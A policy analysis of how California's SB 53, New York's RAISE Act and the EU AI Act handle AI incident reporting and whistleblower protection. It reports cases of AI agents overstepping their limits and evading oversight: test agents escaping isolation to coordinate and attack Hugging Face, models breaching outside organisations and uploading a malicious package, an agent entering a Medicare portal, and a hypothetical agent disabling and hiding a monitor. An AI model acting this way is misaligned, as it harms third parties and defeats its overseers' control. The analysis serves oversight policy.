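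The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, uses the same four categories in almost the same words. The original RAISE Act had a broader definition, similar to the one in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Both definitions covered a model acting without a user's request, as well as a critical failure of the developer's controls, when the event increased the risk of very large harm, even if it hurt nobody. New York dropped its broader definition when it aligned its law with California's.

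The EU's definition of a "serious incident" covers much smaller harms, including a single death. Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as set out in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

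The draft guidance explains these terms for high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models. Providers of these models have a separate duty to report serious incidents under Article 55, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template follows the Code of Practice, which contains the reporting deadlines.

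In the copy of the Code hosted by the Future of Life Institute, signatories have five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights. The Act's definition of a serious incident has no such category, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. A developer could therefore argue that a break-in that did little damage was not a serious incident, so the five-day deadline did not apply. The Commission could answer that a deadline for reporting cyberattacks makes little sense unless they count as serious incidents. It seems to prefer this broader reading, since Virkkunen has said that companies always have to report incidents.

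### Deadlines

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, ordinary cases | 15 days | Discovering the critical safety incident | Cal OES |
| RAISE Act, ordinary cases (from 2027) | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | The DFS office |
| Both state laws, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovering that the incident poses this risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
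| Code of Practice, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above | As above |
| Code of Practice, death | 10 days | As above | As above |
| Code of Practice, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | As above | As above |

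The Code gives signatories less time to report a cyberattack than a death, presumably because an attack may still be spreading. Signatories must report an incident if they think it reasonably likely that their model was responsible. They may miss a deadline only "in exceptional circumstances".

The 24-hour rule in the state laws is less useful to AI regulators than it sounds. A developer could meet the deadline by warning the police about an imminent danger, without telling Cal OES, California's emergency agency. Cal OES might then learn of it only from the police or from a later report under the 15-day rule.

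SB 53's main reporting deadline also depends on when a company is considered to have discovered an incident. Suppose engineers notice on 1 March that an agent has disabled a monitoring tool and hidden the change. On 20 March, the company's lawyers conclude that the agent's behavior demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The company could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident on 20 March and had until 4 April to report it. This argument is much harder to make under New York's rule, because the 72 hours can begin when the company learns the underlying facts, before its lawyers reach a conclusion.

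In both states, the reporting deadline starts to run only once someone notices an incident. A developer that rarely reads its agents' logs may therefore never have an incident to report, although its framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents. The Code addresses this problem more directly by requiring signatories to look for incidents in outside sources, such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases.

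The required contents also differ. A report to Cal OES must include a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A report under the Code must cover the chain of events, the harm and the victims, the model's role and the company's response. The company must later add an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

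Officials can check these details. If a developer reports that a safeguard failed on 3 June, the AI Office can ask for that day's logs and compare them with the victim's. A two-sentence statement to Cal OES, even if true, could give the agency little idea of what to ask for next.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also wants providers to track and document information that could explain an incident before one occurs, because such information is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider learns of the incident. The firm adds that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which may make it easier for a company's lawyers to approve one.

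### Who can read the reports

Incident reports are confidential in California, New York and the EU. SB 53 exempts them from California's Public Records Act. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The DFS office in New York has similar discretion and must consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General. In the EU, the AI Act's general confidentiality rules apply.

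As with the internal-use summaries, this secrecy hinders both attackers and outside critics. It may also make the reports more detailed, since companies would probably write less if competitors could read them. LawAI adds that it is unclear what consequences a report to Cal OES will have.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and the legislature a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's yearly reports start in 2028 and must also cover other developments relevant to the law and any changes the office recommends to it. Neither state's report may include information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

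There are so few large developers that even an anonymous description could identify one, so Cal OES may publish little beyond totals. Readers could conclude from a total of zero for 2026 that Cal OES had not counted the summer's break-ins as critical safety incidents, but they could not tell from a total of one which event it had counted.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack by OpenAI's agents. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, during a test of the agents' hacking ability, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. By 20 July OpenAI had found that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Commission officials said that OpenAI had informed them before its role became public, which would put the notification in the second half of July.

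In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, looked into what happened during the test. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

Nobody has reported an injury or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so whether the incident qualifies under SB 53 depends on the fourth category, deception. It arguably qualifies because the agents coordinated outside the channels OpenAI had set up. The test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply. SB 53 also associates cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight with catastrophic risk.

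The opposing argument is probably stronger. Agents can escape a test environment, or use a channel nobody thought to block, without deceiving anyone. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. California would have to show both that the agents had used deception to defeat OpenAI's controls and that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of mass casualties or enormous damage.

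*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) treats the attack as outside SB 53. Scott Wiener, the law's author, told Pho that this was a mistake. The Attorney General's lawsuit over the attack relies on other laws, which is consistent with Pho's reading.

Whether OpenAI had to report the attack under EU law depends on facts that are not public. If the attack exposed the personal data of Hugging Face's European users, it might have breached EU data protection law, which protects fundamental rights, and so met the Act's definition. Serious damage to Hugging Face's property would also meet it. If neither occurred, OpenAI's duty to report would depend on whether the Code's deadline for cyberattacks can extend the Act's definition.

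### Anthropic's review of its past tests

Anthropic found its own incidents by reviewing old test runs. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests it had set up incorrectly. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations* (2026). In one case, the Mythos 5 model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library where programmers download software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

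Commission officials said that Anthropic, too, had told them before it told the public. They therefore knew by 30 July, more than three months after the earliest test if that test took place in early April. Anthropic does not seem to have said publicly when its review found the first break-in, so outsiders cannot tell how long it waited to report the incidents after learning of them.

This case is weaker under SB 53 than the Hugging Face case. No one reported an injury, and because the test set-up was faulty, the models seem to have reached real systems without having to deceive Anthropic. The definition focuses on deception and physical harm, even though a model that attacks a real company after being connected to the internet by mistake may be very dangerous.

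The case also shows how a reporting deadline that starts at discovery can reward companies for not looking. Anthropic had kept records of its old tests and chose to search them. If it had deleted the records or left them unread, it would have had nothing to disclose, and the victims might never have learned whose model had attacked them. A regulator that punishes every late discovery could therefore discourage the reviews it needs. It could reduce this risk by requiring developers to review their test logs on a fixed schedule, so that searching would not put a company at a disadvantage.

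### The Medicare portal

The longest known delay involved a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent gained access to the portal in June. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it to the government on 10 September.

That was between ten and forty days after OpenAI learned of it, depending on the date in August. The table applies each rule's deadline to the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, as if both had met the legal definitions and the RAISE Act had already been in force. For the Medicare case, it uses the date most favourable to OpenAI.

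| Rule | Hugging Face, if OpenAI knew on 20 July | Medicare portal, if OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 23 July | 3 September |
| Code of Practice, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 25 July | 5 September |
| SB 53, 15 days | 4 August | 15 September |

Even on that assumption, a report on 10 September would have missed the New York and European deadlines. It would have met California's deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August. Telling the government responsible for the portal would not have satisfied any of the three rules, because they require reports to go to other recipients.

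The event probably fell outside all of them. Access to a health insurance portal is serious for the people whose records it may contain, but it does not by itself cause death or bodily injury, and it is far from a catastrophe as SB 53 defines one. The AI Act protects fundamental rights through obligations in EU law, which would rarely cover the records of Australian patients. The AI Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic which incidents had affected Europe, perhaps partly because of this limit.

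### What Cal OES has received

It is not publicly known how many incident reports Cal OES has received, or whether any concerned these three events. The agency takes reports through a secure portal run by its cybersecurity centre. The public page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no totals. In the official register of agency reports, the State of California's entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027 and showed no filing in August 2026.

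Companies could report no incidents to Cal OES without breaking the law. OpenAI disclosed more than 80 losses of control to the Attorney General, many of which may have been trivial. It could lawfully have reported none of them to Cal OES unless one injured someone or involved deception of the kind SB 53 describes.

SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer can then comply by following that rule. The federal rule need not require reports to California, so Cal OES might not learn of incidents reported to the federal government. New York has the same option but requires developers to send its office a copy of each federal report.

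### Proposals to widen the definition

The summer's break-ins persuaded several of those involved that SB 53 was too narrow. In August, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI had called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards". On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend the reporting requirement to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state's recommendations, published on 18 November, propose safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. The legislature would have to change the law before developers had to report more.

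A wider definition would also cause problems. If developers had to report every time an agent left its test environment, a few companies could send hundreds of reports a year, most of them about harmless errors. Cal OES has no dedicated AI specialists to sort them, and companies could hide an alarming case among dozens of minor ones.

The state could avoid much of this by separating urgent reports from routine ones. It could require developers to report any unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system within days, whether or not anyone was hurt. All three 2026 events would have counted as urgent. Developers could report other losses of control as a quarterly count, with a line or two about each. The counts would show trends, and a sudden fall might prompt officials to ask whether a company had become safer or had changed how it counted.

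The Code of Practice uses the term "near miss" for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. When signatories report a serious incident, they must include any pattern of near misses that they can reasonably assume is connected to it. The incident-reporting rules do not require a separate report for a near miss alone.

Aviation regulators have long treated near misses as some of their most useful evidence. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report them in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and has run the reporting system since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does regulate them, generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical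 industries for lessons that might apply to AI. They found that the basic design choices include how far a risk must have materialised before it is reported, who reports, who receives the reports and whether reporting is compulsory.

The aviation model would not transfer easily to frontier AI. A pilot who reports a near miss is one of many thousands, so NASA can remove the name and publish the lesson. A report about a loss of control at one of the largest AI companies would often identify the company even after careful editing. A confidential system might help developers learn from one another, but the enforcement agency would still need its own reports.

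### Why a low count proves little

A developer's incident count depends on how often things go wrong, how many of those failures it notices and how many it classifies as reportable. Suppose two companies each lose control of an agent 40 times in a year, and a quarter of those cases meet the legal definition. One company reads its logs closely, notices 36 of the cases and reports nine. The other notices eight and reports two, so it appears safer even though both lost control equally often.

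Regulators that rely on incident reports can miss most incidents, as happened with medical devices in the United States. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Medical Devices: Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting* (1986) that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had heard about fewer than 1% of the device problems that hospitals had experienced. More serious problems were less likely to be reported. Hospitals had no general legal duty to report to the FDA until Congress created one in 1990.

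Frontier developers have a legal duty to report incidents, as do medical device manufacturers, who generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or certain malfunctions. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million first reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% of these reports on time. They filed 4.5% between one and six months after learning of the event, and 9.1% after more than six months. The remaining reports had missing or invalid dates.

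The study could measure only reports that eventually arrived, so it probably understates the problem. It also concerns an industry whose regulator can send inspectors to a factory to compare its complaint files with its reports. Neither Cal OES nor the AI Office has an express power to make such visits to model developers.

AI incidents may be easier to count than medical device failures because agents usually leave a detailed record of their actions. A company can search old records for incidents it missed, as Anthropic did, whereas a hospital often cannot reconstruct how a pump failed months ago. But the agents in a single large test can produce more text than any team could read, and a company has little commercial reason to search it for incidents that could cause legal trouble.

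In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. The companies may still have had internal procedures. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans for AI safety incidents, including thresholds for escalating them. But without a published procedure, outsiders could not check when an employee was supposed to raise an alarm or who decided whether to tell the authorities.

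Incident reports are more useful for disproving a developer's claims than for confirming them. If a company promises in its framework that its test agents cannot reach the internet, one report of an agent that did is strong evidence against the claim, while a year without reports is only weak evidence for it. A regulator that trusted the company's monitoring could reasonably give the lack of reports more weight, but it would first need to examine the monitoring.

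### Reports from outside the company

Regulators can partly make up for missing developer reports by accepting reports from other people. Cal OES must let members of the public report critical safety incidents through its portal, and the DFS office must do the same in New York. Both agencies must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. A victim such as Hugging Face could report an attack this way if it knew that the attacker was an AI model and could explain why the attack met the narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

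The European channel collects reports from further along the supply chain. Signatories of the Code must make it easier for users, and for companies that modify their models or build products on them, to report incidents to the signatory or directly to the authorities. A bank that uses a developer's model in its own software may see a failure that the developer cannot, because the bank holds the customer records and knows what the software did next. But the bank may hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on.

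If outside reports became common enough, a regulator could use them to estimate how many incidents a developer had left out. Epidemiologists use a method called capture–recapture to do this for diseases that doctors under-report. Suppose a developer reports 24 incidents in a year, and victims, journalists and business customers report 10 to the regulator. If 8 of those 10 also appear in the developer's reports, the developer is reporting about 80% of incidents, and the total is about 24 × 10 ÷ 8 = 30. If only 2 of them appear, the estimate rises to 120.

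The method assumes that the two sources find incidents independently. But both are more likely to find a conspicuous attack on another company than a less visible failure in a laboratory, so the estimate would tend to be too low. The method also needs more than a handful of cases, so the three events of 2026 would be too few.

When an AI agent deceives its developer during an internal test, no one outside the company is harmed or sees it happen. If the company decides not to report it, the regulator will probably hear about it only from someone who works there.

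## Whistleblowers as a substitute for inspection

An employee can tell a regulator about a record that officials do not know exists. Suppose a developer tests a model for biological risk in March and gets a worrying score. It repeats the test in April with different instructions, gets a lower score and describes only the April test in its report to the AI Office. Officials who asked for the full April results would receive a complete and truthful answer, but they would learn about the March test only if someone on the team told them.

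The European Commission says whistleblowers need protection because people who work for an organisation are often the first to know about a breach. Their help is especially valuable to a regulator with too few staff to search for breaches itself. California has already sought insiders' help in its case against OpenAI by publicly asking anyone with relevant information to come forward.

An engineer who blows the whistle may lose her job and her shares, and her employer may sue her. How much the law protects her depends on her role, what she reports, whom she tells and where she works.

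### Whom California protects

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", which it defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The text published by the California Legislature mentions only employees, and a California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of contractors among the final amendments. However, Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as protecting "employees or contractors".

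The omission matters because frontier developers often hire contractors to test models and try to defeat their safeguards. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that he counts as an employee. The outside firms that evaluate models get no protection.

It is also unclear which employees are covered. Under a broad reading, anyone who works on information security is covered, because stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident, but under a narrow reading only the team that deals with catastrophic risk is. A court may have to decide, and until then an engineer covered only by the broad reading cannot be sure she is protected before she reports.

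Employees outside these roles still have some protection. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of state or federal law, including SB 53. A sales engineer is protected, for example, if she reports that her company published a false statement about its safety framework. Only covered employees are protected when they report a grave danger that breaks no law.

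The whistleblower protections in earlier drafts of SB 53 covered contractors and board members as well as all employees. Legislators narrowed the bill between 2 and 5 September 2025, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the newspaper that companies feared for their trade secrets and reputations, and that wider protection would have let more people use it unfairly. These concerns are a better argument against protecting leaks to the press than against protecting reports to the Attorney General, which SB 53 exempts from the public records law.

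### What they may report

A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, or a "specific and substantial" danger to public health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk. In either case, she needs only reasonable cause to believe that her information shows the violation or danger. She can report a skipped test or a false statement even if it has harmed nobody, so San Francisco Public Press reads the law too narrowly in suggesting that, apart from predicted catastrophes, it protects safety reports only after someone has been hurt.

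The threshold for reporting a danger is nevertheless very high. LawAI points out that the wording seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths, and that a model might threaten hundreds of people in separate incidents without meeting the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. An engineer would have to estimate the scale of a possible disaster to know whether the law protected her.

Reporting a broken rule is easier, but what employees can report depends on what the company has promised. Suppose an engineer had seen an OpenAI agent enter the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. The event was probably too small to involve a catastrophic risk, but she could report a breach if the company had promised in its framework to keep test agents off the internet. She would have much less to report if it had promised only "appropriate controls". A vague framework therefore leaves employees with fewer problems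 they can report under legal protection.

SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's managers, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not expressly protect a report to a journalist, even in an emergency. It also does not protect a report to Cal OES about a danger that does not involve a violation of law, although Cal OES receives the companies' own incident reports.

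### The internal channel and the remedy

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report concerns to the company anonymously. Each month, the company must update the employee who made the report on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share each report and its response with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in that report.

The channel could help a regulator even though it sends nothing to the state. If an engineer reports in May that the company skipped a test, the directors should hear of it by the end of the summer. The Attorney General could later subpoena the report, and the company would struggle to argue that a false statement it made about the test in September was an honest mistake.

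An employee who reports anonymously inside a company may still be identified. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not forbid the company from trying to identify her, and she may be one of very few people with access to the facts. She needs only good faith to submit a report, but to be protected under the law if the company punishes her, she must show that she had reasonable cause for her belief.

If a developer retaliates, the employee can sue. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. This demanding standard helps employees because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives.

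A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The employee may also recover damages and legal costs, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Damages and legal costs are likely to deter a company more than the state's fine, which LawAI puts at up to $10,000 per violation. SB 53's $1 million penalties do not apply to retaliation.

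### New York and the federal bill

The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection. New York relies instead on its general employment law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law covers contractors, and according to LawAI, it applies even if the danger threatens only one person. AI contractors therefore have better protection in New York than in California.

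No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

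In June 2026, two members of the House released a broader proposal, the draft "Great American AI Act", which includes whistleblower protections but would also override state rules on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Employees could gain a right to report violations, but California could lose some of the rules they might have reported developers for breaking.

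| Law | Who has protection | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of SB 53; specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees, but not contractors | Breaches of state or federal law |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
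| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff, among others | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities; breaches of federal law; a company's failure to respond to certain dangers |

### The European channel

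The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can send a report and supporting documents in any EU language, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who is answering.

Three staff members receive all reports made through the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel, and they need the whistleblower's consent to pass identifying details to anyone outside, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies and advised the AI Office on the channel's policies. It says the commitments look promising but it cannot verify them in practice. The AI Office has promised to acknowledge a report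 within seven days. It should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

The AI Office also runs two complaint channels that are not anonymous. One excludes complaints about the duties of model providers, and the other is for companies that build products on somebody else's model, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. An engineer who used the wrong one could reveal her name without getting her complaint considered.

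Confidentiality was the main protection for users of the anonymous channel during its first eight months. Since 2 August 2026, they have also had legal protection against retaliation. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* protects far more people than SB 53, including contractors and their staff, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and people who have left the company. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report, which could matter to couples in which both partners work in AI. People who report anonymously remain protected if the company later identifies them.

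The Directive forbids dismissal, demotion, pay cuts, harassment and other reprisals. As under SB 53, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. Koivula and Koch, in a guide published by the Future of Life Institute, add that whistleblowers sometimes keep their protection if they go public, for example when the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

Koivula and Koch wrote their guide before the AI Office's channel opened, and expected reports to national authorities to receive the strongest protection. The Directive largely removes this difference, because it protects reports to EU bodies under the same conditions as reports to national authorities. But an employee has to enforce her rights through her own country's law implementing the Directive, and the Commission found in 2024 that several countries' laws gave too little protection against retaliation.

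The dispute over unreleased models affects whistleblowers as well as developers. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, according to the text kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, and Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks from purely internal use. An engineer in Paris who reported that an unreleased model had escaped might still be protected if the courts later decided that the Act did not apply, because the Directive requires only that she had reasonable grounds to believe that it did, and lawyers themselves disagree on that question.

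### An engineer in San Francisco who writes to Brussels

Suppose an engineer employed in San Francisco learns that her company misled the AI Office by reporting biological-risk results from an earlier version as results for the model it released in Europe. She sends an account and two internal documents through the anonymous channel.

The AI Office can use a report from an AI developer's employee in San Francisco, because its whistleblowing channel is open to people outside the EU. But if her company identifies her and fires her, the EU Whistleblower Directive will probably not help. AIWI says that an employee in California gets no EU protection against retaliation, and Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive protects workers only if EU law governs the working relationship. She might be protected if a European subsidiary employed her under an EU contract and had sent her to San Francisco.

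California law offers little more protection to an employee who reports a breach of the EU AI Act to the European Commission. SB 53 protects reports to the state Attorney General or a federal authority, but not to the Commission. Labor Code section 1102.5 protects reports to a "government or law enforcement agency", and she could argue that this includes a foreign one. But the section covers violations of state and federal law, not of the EU AI Act, so she would have to show that the same facts also revealed a breach of an American law, such as a false statement that the company had followed its framework.

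Federal securities law may help if the company also misled its investors. AIWI suggests that reporting this to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, could protect her. She would have to tell the SEC as well as Brussels, because the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the main federal protection for securities whistleblowers covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

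The two documents create a separate danger, because the company could sue her for disclosing trade secrets if she sent them to Brussels, even if they proved her allegation. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not mention foreign officials. She would take less risk by describing the documents and letting the AI Office demand them from the company.

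Her safest course is probably to consult a lawyer and report the false statement to California's Attorney General first. State law would protect that report. If she then wrote to Brussels and lost her job, the company might claim that it fired her only for the second report. A court would have to decide whether that was a legitimate, independent reason.

An engineer in California can't rely on the state to pass her report to the EU's AI Office. SB 53 lets the Attorney General send employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign regulators. The AI Office has authority over many companies whose engineers work in California, yet those engineers' main protection when they write to it is anonymity.

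### Retaliation at OpenAI

Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). San Francisco Public Press reports that William Saunders, another former researcher, told a Senate hearing that the agreement also barred people from revealing that they had signed it.

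In May 2024, after press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity and released most former employees from the non-disparagement clause. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter warning that confidentiality agreements still kept staff from raising concerns. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

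SB 53 addresses part of that complaint. It protects some reports about dangers that break no law, and it forbids developers to make contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting to the Attorney General. But it does not ban non-disparagement agreements altogether, so a company may still be able to pay a departing engineer not to talk to journalists. The law also has no provision on equity. A fired employee usually loses her unvested shares and may wait years for a court to compensate her.

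A more recent case shows how hard it is for outsiders to recognise retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were not a factor. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove that her objections had played a part.

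SB 53's rules on proof would make such a case easier to bring, but only for an employee who had made a protected report. Child safety falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so unless her objections also concerned a breach of the law, she might have had no whistleblower claim in California, whatever the company's motive.

Little public information exists on how many AI employees have reported concerns to the authorities. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish yearly anonymised summaries of reports from covered employees. The Commission does not appear to have published the number of reports received through its own channel.

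### Evidence from corporate fraud

Economists have studied whistleblowers in other industries for much longer. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

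Financial rewards seem to have made employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who reveals that a company has defrauded the government can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. These lawsuits are common in health care, where the government is a major customer. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

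The same study found that in 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person claimed to have been fired, forced out or given significantly different work for speaking up.

The sample contains only frauds that somebody discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024) estimated that about two-thirds of frauds go undetected. If employees expose 17% of the detected third, they expose about 6% of all frauds. This figure is rough because the two studies measured fraud differently, but it suggests how much a regulator would miss if it relied on employees to report violations.

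Since 2010, the SEC has been able to pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects when a case brings in more than $1 million. Koivula and Koch report that the programme has led to over $6.3 billion in sanctions. The total does not show how many of the cases the SEC would have found without whistleblowers.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated the programme's effect in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). They compared companies for which the threat of whistleblowing was new with companies that already faced similar state laws because state pension funds owned their shares. The federal programme changed less for the second group. Berger and Lee found that it reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud in the first group by 12% to 22% relative to the second, which is useful but leaves most of the fraud in place.

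Neither the AI Office nor SB 53 offers whistleblowers rewards. If the Commission fined a developer $60 million and paid awards at the SEC's rates, a whistleblower would receive between $6 million and $18 million, far more than Kokotajlo had at stake. Under the SEC's rules, reporting a single violation of SB 53 would earn her nothing, because the maximum penalty is $1 million and the SEC pays awards only when penalties exceed that amount.

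Rewards also attract weak tips. In its 2023 fiscal year, the SEC received more than 18,000 tips and made awards to 68 people, most of whom had probably reported years earlier. An AI regulator would receive far fewer tips, but three officials could still fall behind reading hundreds.

### The chance that somebody speaks

A simple formula shows how much depends on the number of people who know about a breach. If n people know, and each has a chance p of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

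1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The formula assumes that people decide independently. Nobody has measured p for frontier developers, so the table assumes 1%.

| People who know | Chance of a report within one year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 78% |
| 20 | 18% | 45% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% |

Even if 50 people know about a violation, it takes about 17 months for the chance that at least one of them has reported it to exceed 50%, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

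These chances can be enough to deter a breach if the fine is large. Under the maximum European fine, an 8% chance of detection would deter a company with $20 billion in turnover from a breach worth $50 million to it, and nine people who knew about the breach would provide that chance. If the Commission could prove only half of the breaches it heard about, 19 people would have to know. Under SB 53's $1 million penalty, no number of potential whistleblowers would deter the same breach.

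Legal protection changes p, each person's yearly chance of speaking. Suppose 30 of the 50 people are contractors, and each has a 0.2% chance instead of 1% because California does not protect them. The chance of at least one report in a year then falls from 39% to 23%.

A company can also reduce the number of potential whistleblowers by restricting access to information. It often has good reasons to do this, since information is easier to steal when more people can read it. But the same restrictions can leave each employee knowing too little to recognize a problem. For example, an engineer who ran a test may never read the company's report to the AI Office, and the person who wrote the report may never have heard of the test, so neither knows that anything is wrong.

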